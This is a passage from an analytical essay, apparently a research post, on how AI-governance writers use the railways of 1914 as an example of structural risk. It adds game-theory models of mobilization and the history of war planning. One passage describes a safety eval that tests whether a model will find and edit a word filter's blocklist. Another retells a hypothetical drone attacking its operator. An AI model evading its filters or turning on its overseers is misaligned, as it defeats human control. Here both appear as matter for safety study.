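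In 1914, railway technology supposedly put governments under pressure, whereas at Uber, pressure from careers and the market made the technology more dangerous. The article's next example, autonomous weapons, is closer to 1914. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought that the United States would hand weapons decisions to machines only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Everyone might know that the systems were prone to accidents and build them anyway, for fear of being slower.

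Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this is harder to fix between countries than within one. A legislature, regulator or court can change the incentives of every car company at once, although the NTSB found that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient. Countries have no such authority above them. Europe in 1914, which Gavin called under-institutionalized, was in much the same position.

### A view of risk or a kind of risk?

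In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask analysts to "complement" the accident and misuse perspectives with a structural one. The same risk can be viewed from more than one of these perspectives. The Uber crash, for example, was plainly an accident, and they argue that incentives made it more likely.

The railway passage encourages readers to see structural risk as a third kind of risk, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress there that a technology can do harm without misuse or malfunction. Their opening remark that some kinds of risk "do not fit neatly" into the existing pair encourages the same reading. But they mostly write about a structural perspective, structural causes or structural pressures, and the term "structural risks" appears only in the final paragraph.

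Clarke and Whittlestone treat "structural" as a perspective one can take on any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if people's incentives changed. They accept defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as whoever does so admits that the category has vague edges. One of them later wrote in the comments that even this was probably more abstraction than people needed, since harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

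If structural risk is a perspective, it makes sense to ask how the railways affected everyone's incentives in 1914 even if the general staffs blundered and some leaders wanted war. Putting 1914 in a separate category of structural risk requires the much stronger claim that those incentives mattered more than the blunders and ambitions.

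## Who used the example afterwards, and who replaced it?

Few of the writers who drew on the 2019 article seem to have kept its railway example. Dafoe returned to it in an interview more than five years later, but drew a different lesson from it. In the meantime, he and others writing about structural risk had turned to examples involving engines, oil, coal and crises other than that of 1914.

Three of the later texts are Dafoe's. *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the case for working on AI governance. *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, gave an academic version around 2022. Dafoe discussed structural risk again on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. The interview was probably recorded in autumn 2024, since he mentions that year's Nobel prizes and some meetings due in November.

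Clarke and Whittlestone published their forum post in 2022. Justin, another contributor to the forum, called for more work on structural risks in 2023 or later. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised May 2025) built the idea into a framework. robertsdavidn told the railway story in a newsletter post about AI as an existential risk. The table compares their examples with the usual story's four claims, about speed, all-or-nothing plans, irreversibility and interlocking between states.

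| Text | Historical example | Railway claims | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Railways and the First World War | Speed, all-or-nothing plans | A "prominent interpretation" that scholars still debate |
| Dafoe, 2020 essay | Combustion engine | None | |
| Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022 | Fossil fuels | None | |
| Dafoe, handbook chapter, about 2022 | Earlier general purpose technologies, including railways | None | |
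| Justin, 2023 or later | Crude oil and coal | None | |
| Kilian, 2024, revised 2025 | Fossil fuels, with railways as one link; submarines | None | Calls direct links between technology and conflict "tenuous" |
| Dafoe's interview with 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | Cuban Missile Crisis, then railways | Speed (as first-strike advantage), irreversibility | "according to a number of historians" |
| robertsdavidn, newsletter post | Railways before 1914 | Speed | States the planners' reasoning as fact |

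### The combustion engine

Many readers of Dafoe's 2020 essay pictured AI as a single machine far cleverer than any human. Accident and misuse are natural categories for harm from such a machine, because somebody could have stepped in just before it happened. Dafoe also asked readers to picture a large population of different AI systems, and to think of AI as a general purpose technology that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. He thought these cases needed a structural lens as well, and he illustrated it with the combustion engine. He wrote that its harms include "urban sprawl, blitzkrieg offensive warfare, strategic bombers, and climate change", and that it is hard to blame any one person or group for them.

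That description fits sprawl and climate change well, since they came from millions of people's ordinary choices over decades, but it is a strange one for blitzkrieg. Germany's leaders decided to invade Poland and France, which looks like a plain case of misuse. Dafoe presumably means that nobody can blame the people who developed engines for making fast offensive war possible. But 1914 would have been a much better example than 1939 of a war that nobody in particular caused.

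Dafoe also makes a weaker claim about individuals in the essay. The 2019 article assumed that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. In the essay, Dafoe claims only that it is harder to *see* a single agent whose behaviour one could change, so there might be such a person whom nobody has noticed.

The harms are also slower. The essay says the impacts of technology may be "diffuse, uncertain, delayed", which is true of a century of car exhaust but not of the four mobilization orders issued from 30 July to 1 August 1914.

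Dafoe was still interested in war, and he lists several ways in which AI could make it more likely, including better sensors that threaten nuclear forces and shifts in the balance between attack and defence. On the second, he cites Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, which has its own account of 1914. So by 2020 he was drawing on the political science through which the railway example had probably reached him, but he chose a new illustration for the theory.

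The longest historical passage in the essay describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed in 1945 and 1946 to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. Dafoe stresses how much depended on particular people. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

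In the 80,000 Hours interview he says much the same about crises in general, and gives it as a reason for moving to Google DeepMind, where he could advise the people making decisions. This is in tension with the assumption that one agent rarely makes much difference. He suggests reconciling the two by distinguishing situations that counteract whatever anyone tries to do from those that give a well-placed person a lot of influence. The 1914 example works only if July 1914 was mostly the first kind of situation, but it was also a crisis, and he thinks individuals matter most in crises.

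### The handbook chapter

The handbook chapter has nearly all the parts of the railway story, but Dafoe never combines them. He lists rail transport among general purpose technologies and remarks that a slow prototype railway would have looked harmless. He gives the military general staff as an example of an organization that adds to a state's intelligence. He explains the security dilemma and says that countries may become aggressive when they expect to rise or fall. He also lists "extreme first-strike advantages" among the ways AI could increase the risk of great power war.

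One likely reason Dafoe didn't need the 1914 example is that he had begun to use "structural risk" mainly for a different effect. In 2019 the railways illustrated how a technology changes the conditions under which people make decisions. In the chapter, he cites the 2019 article for an effect in the other direction, in which a race to build advanced AI pushes competitors to cut corners on safety. His examples of that are Uber's self-driving cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice.

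For a race between states, he uses a model instead of a historical case. In a game called the war of attrition, two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. On standard assumptions, each player's expected loss from the risk is a third of the prize's average value. (In the simplest textbook case, each side's private value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average value is a half and the expected loss is a sixth.) If leaders think that winning would improve on the present by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, that loss is equivalent to a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

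Dafoe says leaders would be willing to run "up to" this risk, but the figure is an average, so some contests would end sooner and others would go further. He expects real leaders might do worse than the model predicts. They could be overconfident, feel their honour was at stake, or each believe the other side was the reckless one.

This is a different danger from the one in the railway story. In a war of attrition, each side waits as long as it dares for the other to give way, even though the war ends as soon as one side does. In the railway story, holding back is itself dangerous, so a government that believes the story feels that it can't wait at all.

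The chapter calls the war of attrition a standard model of nuclear brinkmanship, so the model fits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. When Dafoe mentions Cuba, though, he uses President Kennedy's struggles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to show how hard it is to control a powerful organization that is supposed to serve you. His other examples include the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron.

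His example of speed is more recent than 1914. He warns of a "flash war", the military analyst Paul Scharre's term for fighting that escalates faster than people can manage, and compares fast-moving crises to the "flash crashes" in which financial markets lose huge sums within minutes. Kilian also cites the crash of 2010, when American share prices fell more than a thousand points in minutes, partly because trading programs had misread signals.

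Flash crashes resemble a future war between automated systems more closely than troop trains do, because nobody had to approve each trade, whereas a monarch or minister had to approve each mobilization. But a flash crash is at least partly an accident, since programs that misread signals are not working as intended. It therefore cannot replace the railways as an example of a technology that does harm while working as intended.

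Some academic papers cite the 2019 article without repeating the railway example. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which is about the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks in a single phrase, with a footnote citing the Lawfare article for structural risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes both the Lawfare article and Kilian's paper in its bibliography.

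### Oil, coal and submarines

Fossil fuels are the most common replacement. Clarke and Whittlestone use them, as does Justin, who calls crude oil a "classic example" of structural risk because of rising seas, aggressive oil states, microplastics and dirty city air. He defines structural risks as those in which bad outcomes build up from many events, so that nobody can blame a particular person or action. The railway example would fit that definition poorly, because the war of 1914 followed from a few decisions in a few weeks, and historians know who made most of them.

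Fossil fuels are easier than the railways to use as a brief example. Scientists agree that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, while historians still argue about whether the railways had much to do with the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe spent much of their railway passage on qualifications that are unnecessary for climate change.

The drawback is that pollution and a mobilization race harm people in different ways. A factory gains from burning coal, while some of the harm falls on everyone else. This would be a problem even if there were only one factory, and a government can reduce it with a tax. In a race, each competitor does harm by making the others fall behind.

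Dafoe discussed this in the comments under his 2020 essay. A reader had objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay more for safe cars, and that it does harm only when outsiders bear the cost, though he also mentioned that only 2 percent of Ford buyers had once taken a $27 seatbelt option. Dafoe agreed that the problem gets much worse when outsiders bear the cost. But he argued that competitors can also run excessive risks when they endanger only themselves, because anything one does to improve its chance of winning reduces the others' chances. The railway example illustrates this second problem, while the oil example mostly does not.

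Justin also recalls that the economist William Stanley Jevons worried in *The Coal Question* that Britain would run out of coal. Because Jevons expected a shortage, he didn't explore what would happen if people kept burning more and more coal, which might have led him towards something like climate change. Justin fears that people who worry about misuse and about AI with the wrong goals are making the same mistake. He says he is wary of drawing strong conclusions from past predictions that failed. He is right to be, since he picks two bad forecasts, Jevons's and one by the chemist Svante Arrhenius, and doesn't count the good ones.

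Kilian goes furthest in turning structural risk into a theory. He sorts it into three types:

- Antecedent structural causes, where existing conditions make an AI hazard more likely. An example is a company that releases an untested model because it is racing a competitor.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where AI changes the conditions. If AI helped states find and destroy each other's nuclear weapons, for example, it could undermine deterrence.
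- Deleterious feedback loops, where reactions feed on one another. Kilian says that American limits on China's access to advanced chips led to a black market and sped up China's own chip-making, which in turn adds to the rivalry.

The first two types correspond to the two questions in the 2019 article. Kilian adds the third because he thinks feedback is especially dangerous when a conflict is escalating. He concedes that sorting risks this way is a chicken-and-egg problem, since each type leads to the others.

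The railway story would have been useful to him, because the effect of railways on a government's options belongs to the second type and one mobilization setting off the next is a feedback loop. He mentions railways only in a chain that runs from coal-fired power plants and railways to the combustion engine and the transport of military equipment to the front in the Second World War. He cites "Dafoe, 2020" as one source for this, so he seems to have picked up the newer example along with the idea.

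Kilian also uses the First World War, but for its submarines. He writes that everyone had considered unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships without warning, unthinkable until Germany did it, and that all sides then joined in. His point is that a new weapon and the right incentives can change what states permit themselves. The claim that all sides joined in is too strong for 1914–18, when the unrestricted campaign was essentially Germany's, though the United States and Britain did much the same in the next war. The submarine case also differs from the railway example because Germany knowingly broke a norm, and the sinkings didn't depend on misunderstanding or fear.

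Kilian is fairly relaxed about whether an example really happened. He opens the paper with an American air force colonel's account of a simulated drone that attacked its own operator for getting in the way of its mission. The air force said the next day that this was only a thought experiment. Kilian reports the correction but still uses the example, because researchers had already seen milder failures of the same kind in computer games. That defence is reasonable, but it would be harder to make for the railway example, since none of these writers points to a milder version of July 1914.

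### "A railroad-level eval"

By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe was running a team at Google DeepMind that tests new AI models for dangerous capabilities. In one of these tests, which developers call evals, the team asked a model to write a message while a filter blanked out some of the words it needed. They wanted to see whether the model would notice, look through simulated files, find the list of blocked words and edit it. Google planned to use tests like this one to help decide which safeguards a model needed.

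The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked about structural risks because evals are unlikely to detect them. Dafoe began by saying that structural risk was "not an exclusive category". He said it lies upstream, in the social conditions that make accidents and misuse more or less likely. This is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's view and clearer than the 2019 railway passage.

His first example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the weapons had no relevant defect and the leaders on both sides were legitimate, but their rivalry led them to risk a nuclear war. He had used the same crisis in the handbook to show how hard it is for a president to control his generals. Both readings are plausible, but they suggest different conclusions about how much depended on who was president. If Kennedy had to restrain his own military, a more compliant president might have made war much more likely, which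 makes the crisis an awkward example of structural risk.

Dafoe then called the railway a "compelling" example. He said that, according to a number of historians, it increased first-strike advantage, because whoever mobilized first was thought to gain a great deal. It also made mobilization irreversible, because the schedule was so difficult to stop.

This differs slightly from the 2019 argument. It keeps the need for speed, now explained by the advantage of going first, but replaces the all-or-nothing plan with irreversibility. That makes the example easier to challenge. Even a skeptical reader might accept that staffs could not easily improvise a partial mobilization, but "irreversible" goes further than Gavin's account. The great advantage is also doubtful, because Van Evera thinks a state could gain little time by going first.

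On the other hand, Dafoe claims less about the result. He refers to the railway's impact on "geopolitics at the time" without mentioning 1914 or saying that railways helped cause a war. A greater first-strike advantage would be dangerous even if leaders in 1914 had wanted war for other reasons, so he no longer has to show that the war was mostly defensive. That was the most doubtful part of the 2019 version.

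The lesson has also changed. In 2019 the railways illustrated that a technology can do harm without misuse or malfunction. In the interview, Dafoe uses them to argue that nobody could have found the danger by examining the technology. He says it is hard to read the geopolitical effects off the steel rails, and that "a railroad-level eval would not tell you this implication".

As a point about testing trains, this is surely right. A perfect test of a locomotive would have measured its speed and load, and would have revealed nothing about the Russian army or the Schlieffen Plan. But the effects of railways could be seen at the time by other means. In the 1903 memorandum on the line to Seistan, the British worked out how a railway would change the military balance with Russia, and German leaders watched Russia's new lines with alarm. Both were studying the railways together with the armies and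 the borders, and they usually responded by building more railways or acting before the other side's were ready.

Dafoe also describes "evals in the wild", his term for observing how people use a technology once they have it. He warns that these can come after a capability has existed for some time. The nearest equivalent for railway mobilization was probably the war of 1870. Every general staff learned from Prussia's success that fast mobilization wins wars, but the war gave them much less reason to ask what would happen in a crisis once all the great powers had learned this.

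He concludes that structural risks need a response from society, typically from government, and an international response if the risk crosses borders. The railway example supports the international part much better than the government part. Governments and their armies already controlled mobilization in 1914, so leaving it to governments would have changed nothing.

The railway example also fits Dafoe's long-standing interest in whether people control technology, the subject of his doctoral research. Some scholars in the 1960s and later wrote as if technology had a will of its own. Others replied that a close look at any episode shows people making choices. Dafoe argues that technology creates new options and "military economic competition" forces everyone to adopt them, since groups that refuse lose out to groups that don't. He thinks close studies of individual decisions are poorly suited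 to explaining patterns across centuries.

That would be a fair reply to a historian who denied that competition spread railways and conscription across Europe. It is less useful against a historian who finds deliberate choices in July 1914, because close study is good at explaining a single month of decisions.

### Starting from the history

Another writer, robertsdavidn, reached the 1914 example without the 2019 article. He writes that he thought of how the First World War started while trying to understand why AI might be our doom. He begins with the war planners of France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, who had a long peace after 1871 in which to prepare, and explains why their mass armies needed railways and hour-by-hour timetables.

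Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the categories of accident and misuse and use the railways to show what those categories leave out. robertsdavidn starts from the planners' problem, and his emphasis on precise timetables is closer to Tuchman and Taylor. He may have known Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Lawfare article, but he could have written his version without it.

Gavin could not have taken the July 1914 example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because his chapter applying it to cyber weapons came out before their Lawfare article. People who write about AI and military crises can get the example from Gavin, Schelling or Van Evera as easily as from that article. Their use of it is therefore weak evidence of the article's influence, unless they also repeat something distinctive to it, such as the contrast with accidents and misuse.

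## How could railways push leaders who wanted peace into war?

The example works only if governments that all preferred peace still ordered their armies to the frontier. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cover this step in half a sentence, and Gavin describes it without asking how strong the pressure on those governments would have to be. A small model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the step easier to examine.

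### Two states and a threshold

Suppose two states face each other in a crisis, and each must choose whether to wait or mobilize before it knows what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to a state, with peace counting as zero. The numbers are illustrative because nobody could measure the real ones, and different numbers would give different thresholds.

| Outcome for a state | Strong first-strike advantage | Weak first-strike advantage |
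|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It mobilizes and the other waits | −3 | −5 |
| It waits and the other mobilizes | −10 | −7 |
| Both mobilize | −6 | −6 |

The governments in both columns want peace, so even a state that gets a head start ends up in a war it would rather have avoided.

With the payoffs in the first column, a government that gives probability p to the other side mobilizing can expect −10p if it waits and −3(1 − p) − 6p, or −3 − 3p, if it mobilizes. Mobilizing is better when −3 − 3p is greater than −10p, which happens when p is above 3/7, about 43 percent. So a government that wants peace and thinks its rival will probably wait may still mobilize.

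Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same number more quickly. Mobilizing when the rival would have waited leaves a government 3 points worse off than waiting. Waiting when the rival mobilizes leaves it 4 points worse off than mobilizing (−10 instead of −6). The government should therefore mobilize once the odds that its rival will mobilize exceed 3 to 4. Schelling (1980) derives the same rule for surprise attacks in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

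Railways matter because they could move a state from the second column to the first. If armies took many months to assemble, a lead of two days would hardly matter. In the second column, the loss from mobilizing by mistake is 5 and the loss from waiting by mistake is only 1, so mobilizing is the better choice only if the chance of attack is above 5/6, about 83 percent. A government could therefore think an attack more likely than not and still wait.

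In both columns, a state does best to wait if the other is sure to wait and to mobilize if the other is sure to mobilize. Peace and war are therefore both stable, in the sense that neither state gains by departing from them alone, and the technology doesn't decide between them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story by Rousseau that Jervis used. A stronger first-strike advantage only reduces the amount of fear it takes to move from peace to war.

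A large enough first-strike advantage would remove the peaceful outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The advantage is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first minus its chance if it attacks second. If this is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of whatever they are fighting over, no peaceful division is safe. With chances of 70 and 30 percent, for example, the advantage is 40 percentage points. If war costs each side 15 percent of the stake, every bargain fails, but if it costs each side 25 percent, some bargains hold.

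Fearon doesn't think leaders in July 1914 were in the gunslingers' position, since they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would honor. That is close to the idea of a lower threshold.

Fear of the future can lower the threshold too. If leaders expect peace to get steadily worse for them, they might value it at −1 instead of 0. Mobilizing by mistake then leaves them 2 worse off than peace, and the threshold falls from 43 to 33 percent. If they value peace below −3, they will mobilize even without fearing an imminent attack, which would be a preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that preventive and pre-emptive wars come from closely related commitment problems, but only pre-emptive war fits a story about leaders who wanted peace.

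### Where the fear comes from

A threshold of 43 percent is still fairly high, so if neither government wanted war, we need to explain why each thought the other so likely to mobilize.

Leaders who want peace might still go to war if each side's fear fed the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through a blunder, irrationality or a hidden wish for war. In his simplest model, the fears did not build on each other. If both chances were below a threshold, which was 50 percent with his payoffs, both players held back and the danger did not grow. If either chance was above it, both attacked. Two players with a 20 percent chance each would therefore hold back, but if one had a 20 percent chance and the other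 80 percent, both would attack at once.

Schelling did find a spiral when he added an unreliable warning system. A government has to decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before reacting. The more danger it sees, the less evidence it should demand, and the more often it will react to a false alarm. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they demanded more evidence, but an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce because neither can see the instructions the other has given its officers. In 1914 the equivalent would be a general staff deciding how seriously to take reports of troop movements across the border.

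The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, derive a spiral in another way. They assume that governments differ in how much they dislike attacking, and that neither government knows how much the other dislikes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of governments would attack in any case. Another 15 percent would attack if they saw more than an 8 percent chance of being attacked, so they attack too, bringing the total to 25 percent. A further 25 percent have a threshold of 20 percent, so they also attack, bringing the total to 50 percent. The remaining half have the threshold of 43 percent from the table, so they attack as well. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Under their assumptions, war can be certain even when very few governments really want it.

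Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to solve a stag hunt, because they could talk to each other. Baliga and Sjöström partly agree. In their model, exchanging friendly messages can help the most peaceful governments cooperate when aggressors are rare enough. But aggressors send friendly messages too, so talk doesn't remove all suspicion. The structural reading of 1914 therefore requires both fast trains and leaders who had some reason to suspect each other of wanting war, even if none of them did.

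### Trains that governments cannot recall

The payoffs in the table treat mobilization as the start of a war, so they assume it is irreversible. Suppose instead that a government could mobilize, find its rival waiting, and call the trains back for a loss of 1. Mobilizing by mistake would then do little harm, and the threshold would drop from 43 to 20 percent. Irreversibility therefore makes a well-informed government *more* reluctant to mobilize.

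Mobilization that can't be reversed also takes away leaders' chance to reconsider, so the first order commits them to war. If two governments that mobilized out of fear could still recall their armies, they would have a chance to notice the mistake and correct it.

The chance to hold back after mobilizing may do less to prevent war than it seems. Baliga and Sjöström, drawing on work by Kydd, describe a model in which mobilizing and attacking are separate steps, and a state that has mobilized can still choose not to attack. In this model, staying at home is a believable sign of peaceful intentions, so mobilizing looks like a sign of hostile ones. If both states mobilize, each becomes alarmed about the other's intentions and they attack each other, even if both wanted only security.

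A government is most dangerous when it wrongly believes it can recall its army. It would mobilize at 20 percent, as a precaution, and start a war without intending to. Whether ministers understood their own plans therefore matters as much as whether those plans allowed a recall.

### Plans without a middle option

Adding a partial mobilization to the first column isolates the effect of all-or-nothing plans. This option gives a state some protection but leaves it unable to attack. If its loss is 1 when the rival waits and 7 when the rival mobilizes fully, the government will wait while p is below 25 percent, mobilize partially between 25 and 67 percent, and mobilize fully above 67 percent. Without the partial option, it switches from waiting to full mobilization at 43 percent. All-or-nothing plans therefore do harm when p is between 43 and 67 percent, because a government that would have mobilized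 partially mobilizes fully instead.

A middle option helps only if the rival can tell it apart from full mobilization. If a partial mobilization looks like the first days of a full one, it could make matters worse, because governments would start using it at 25 percent and alarm their neighbours sooner.

### One state that waits

The two-state model makes it harder to call the war structural. If one state could visibly and credibly commit to waiting, its rival's p would fall to zero. The rival would then get −3 by mobilizing and 0 by waiting, so it would wait too. A change in one government's behaviour would remove the danger, so the model fails the one-agent test.

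A state could help without going that far by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise. Schelling points out that the state itself can gain from this, and he compares it to a business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault. Suppose one state in the first column gave up the ability to start quickly. Its payoff from mobilizing alone might worsen from −3 to −5, and its rival's payoff from being late might improve from −10 to −7. The rival's threshold would then rise from 43 to 75 percent, and the state's own threshold to 56 percent.

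Staying at home is risky because the other side may really want war. Suppose both states are about to mobilize, which would give each a payoff of −6. A state that visibly stays at home instead gets −10 if its rival is an aggressor, and 0 if its rival only wants security and holds back. On these numbers, staying at home is the better choice as long as the chance of facing an aggressor is below 60 percent. Leaders who mobilized anyway must have thought the chance was higher than that, had no way to make a commitment to stay at home believable, or never considered making one.

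Irreversibility matters here as well. A commitment to wait can reassure a rival only before its trains leave, unless it can call them back.

### Several powers and their alliances

With more states, one commitment may not be enough. A state might have two possible enemies that decide independently, and be as badly off if one mobilizes as if both do. If it puts the chance for each at 25 percent, the chance that at least one will mobilize is 44 percent, just over the threshold, although the chance for either enemy alone is below it. If it puts each chance at 50 percent and one enemy makes a completely believable promise not to mobilize, the chance for the other is still 50 percent, so the state still mobilizes. This is much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by a risk that survives a change in one agent's behaviour.

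In 1914, alliances linked the powers' decisions. A state that promises to wait may also have promised to support an ally, and its rival has to guess which promise it will keep. Alliances can also calm a crisis, because if attacking one state brings in its ally, a head start is worth less and the threshold for starting a war goes up. Baliga and Sjöström note both possibilities.

All-or-nothing plans could also spread a local quarrel to states with little interest in it. If a government quarrels with one neighbour but its only plan is to mobilize against two, it has to threaten the second as well.

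Having more powers involved doesn't make every power replaceable, however. If one state's plans connect two otherwise separate quarrels, changing those plans could still keep the quarrels apart. Germany's plan to attack France first is the obvious candidate for such a link.

### What the record of 1914 would have to show

The mechanism requires leaders who preferred peace, believed that mobilizing late would put them at a serious disadvantage, and became afraid enough to act. Irreversible or all-or-nothing plans would make it more dangerous, but it could work without them. Each part would need different documentary evidence.

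- Preference for peace: leaders would have accepted a settlement that was actually available. Private papers count for more here than public statements, because a government that wanted war had good reason to look reluctant. Turning down a workable settlement before any enemy had mobilized would be strong evidence against this part.
- First-strike advantage: leaders, or the officers advising them, believed that delay would cost them ground or time, and used this as a reason for giving the order.
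- Fear: leaders' estimate that the other side would move went up before they decided, and the decision followed from it. If they had already decided when the alarming reports came in, the reports explain at most the timing.
- Irreversibility: a government wanted to stop after giving the order, and could not. It would also count if leaders went to war because they wrongly thought that they could no longer stop.
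- All-or-nothing plans: a government wanted a smaller mobilization that would have met its needs, and gave it up because no workable plan existed.
- Interlocking between states: a power mobilized because another had done so, and would otherwise have held back. The order of events is not enough, since a government that intended to fight anyway might have waited for its rival to go first and take the blame.
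- The railways themselves: the pressure came from the speed and scheduling of trains, and not only from alliances or from a war plan that a staff could have written differently. This is the hardest part to establish, because it means asking what the same leaders would have done with slower armies.

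## Was the rigidity of 1914 an organizational failure?

The organizational reading of 1914 holds that governments had few options because their military staffs had prepared few plans. On this reading, the same tracks could have carried the armies elsewhere if ministers had asked for other timetables in time and officers had drawn them up. The evidence comes mainly from two German episodes and one Russian episode.

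### One German plan instead of two

For some years the German general staff maintained two deployment plans, one sending most of the army west and the other sending it east. The staff stopped work on the eastern plan in April 1913, according to Annika Mombauer's chapter in *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014), edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross. From then on Germany had one plan for every war. The plan allowed for Russian neutrality, in which case the staff would consider where in the west to use the army guarding East Prussia. There was no comparable provision for French neutrality.

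Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wrote his reasons in the margins of a 1912 memorandum by his predecessor, Schlieffen. Schlieffen expected Russia to hold back until the fighting in the west was decided. Moltke disagreed, at least for a war that began between Russia and Austria-Hungary. In that case, he thought Russia would mobilize everything and France would mobilize at the same time. He therefore did not expect the kind of war that a plan for fighting Russia alone was meant for.

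This forecast was reasonable, but a spare plan is useful when the forecast turns out wrong. On 31 July 1914 Germany asked France whether it would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. If France agreed, the German ambassador was to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee. Germany had no way to fight a war against Russia only, so a sincere French promise of neutrality would have been a military embarrassment.

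The railways did not force the staff to drop the eastern plan. Another chapter in the same book, by Gerhard Gross, shows how freely the staff redrew the western deployment when it had time. For 1902–03 Schlieffen planned to put eighteen army corps opposite the French and Luxembourg border. For 1905–06 he lined up seventeen corps further north, as far as the Dutch frontier, for a march through Belgium. Terence Zuber, a former US army officer, has argued that German planning was so flexible that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. Most specialists reject that, and yearly revisions do not show that the staff could have changed its plan in a week.

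Moltke made a second change that left Germany less time in the crisis. Schlieffen had wanted to send part of the army through the Netherlands. Moltke wanted the Dutch to stay neutral so that Germany could trade through their country, which he called a "windpipe", during a blockade. About 600,000 men then had to pass through a gap a few kilometres wide, blocked by the Belgian fortress of Liège. The army had to seize Liège by surprise in the first days, preferably before Germany had declared war. Mombauer concludes that the early moves into Luxembourg and Liège made a last-minute settlement impossible. Schlieffen's route also depended on speed, but it did not require that surprise attack. In this case, the pressure on the diplomats came largely from the staff's choice of route.

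If the rigidity of 1914 was an organizational failure, Germany's civilian government was part of it. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor in writing that attacking France would mean violating Belgian neutrality. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), writes that the political leadership explicitly approved the operational plans. It turned down the generals' requests for a preventive war, yet let them decide how a war would begin. Stein adds that only the emperor coordinated military, political and economic preparations, and that he was not capable of doing so.

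### The Kaiser's request

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, soon after Wilhelm II had signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It seemed to offer British neutrality and a British guarantee of French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east.

Moltke refused. By his own account, written that November after he had lost his post, he told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, and that the result would be a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, who had led the army to victory over Austria and France, would have given a different reply. They settled on letting the armies assemble in the west as planned and moving large forces east afterwards. The Kaiser also had an order telephoned to stop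 the division about to enter Luxembourg. Late that evening a telegram from George V made clear that there was no British offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

After the war Hermann von Staabs, a general who had once headed the staff's railway section, published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (1925), arguing that Moltke had been wrong and that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies to the eastern front. Barbara Tuchman brought the claim to English-speaking readers, and writers still cite it to argue that the railways were not the obstacle.

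Staabs's book is weaker evidence than it sounds. An anonymous reader on the website Weapons and Warfare says that only about 25 of its 85 pages deal with whether the plan could have been changed, and that Staabs argues in general terms without using the details of the old eastern plan. Staabs also had a reputation to defend, because Moltke's answer made the railway section look incapable. In the 1920s German officers were arguing bitterly over who was to blame for losing the war, while the official archive restricted access to the files. Much of the army's archive burned in an Allied air raid in 1945, so his claim would be hard to check now.

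Moltke and Staabs could both have been partly right. Moltke was probably right that switching everything that evening, with no eastern timetable ready, would have caused chaos. But he had given up the eastern timetable himself sixteen months earlier. With a current one available, the Kaiser's request would have been much less absurd, since most of the troops were not due to travel for several days.

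None of this changed the outcome, because the British offer was a misunderstanding. The episode is good evidence that Germany could not have taken up such an offer quickly, but not that the missing plan caused the war. It also counts against the strongest form of the irreversibility claim, because the Kaiser's order did hold the division at the border that evening. Moltke complained that the order upset the plan, not that nobody could carry it out.

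### Partial or general mobilization in Russia

The Russian dispute began on 24 July, when the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, proposed mobilizing only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, to warn Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of staff for only a few months, agreed. His mobilization expert, General Dobrorolsky, then told him that no plan for a partial mobilization existed. Russia's plan had one variant for a war in which Germany turned west and another for one in which it turned east, and both called up the whole army.

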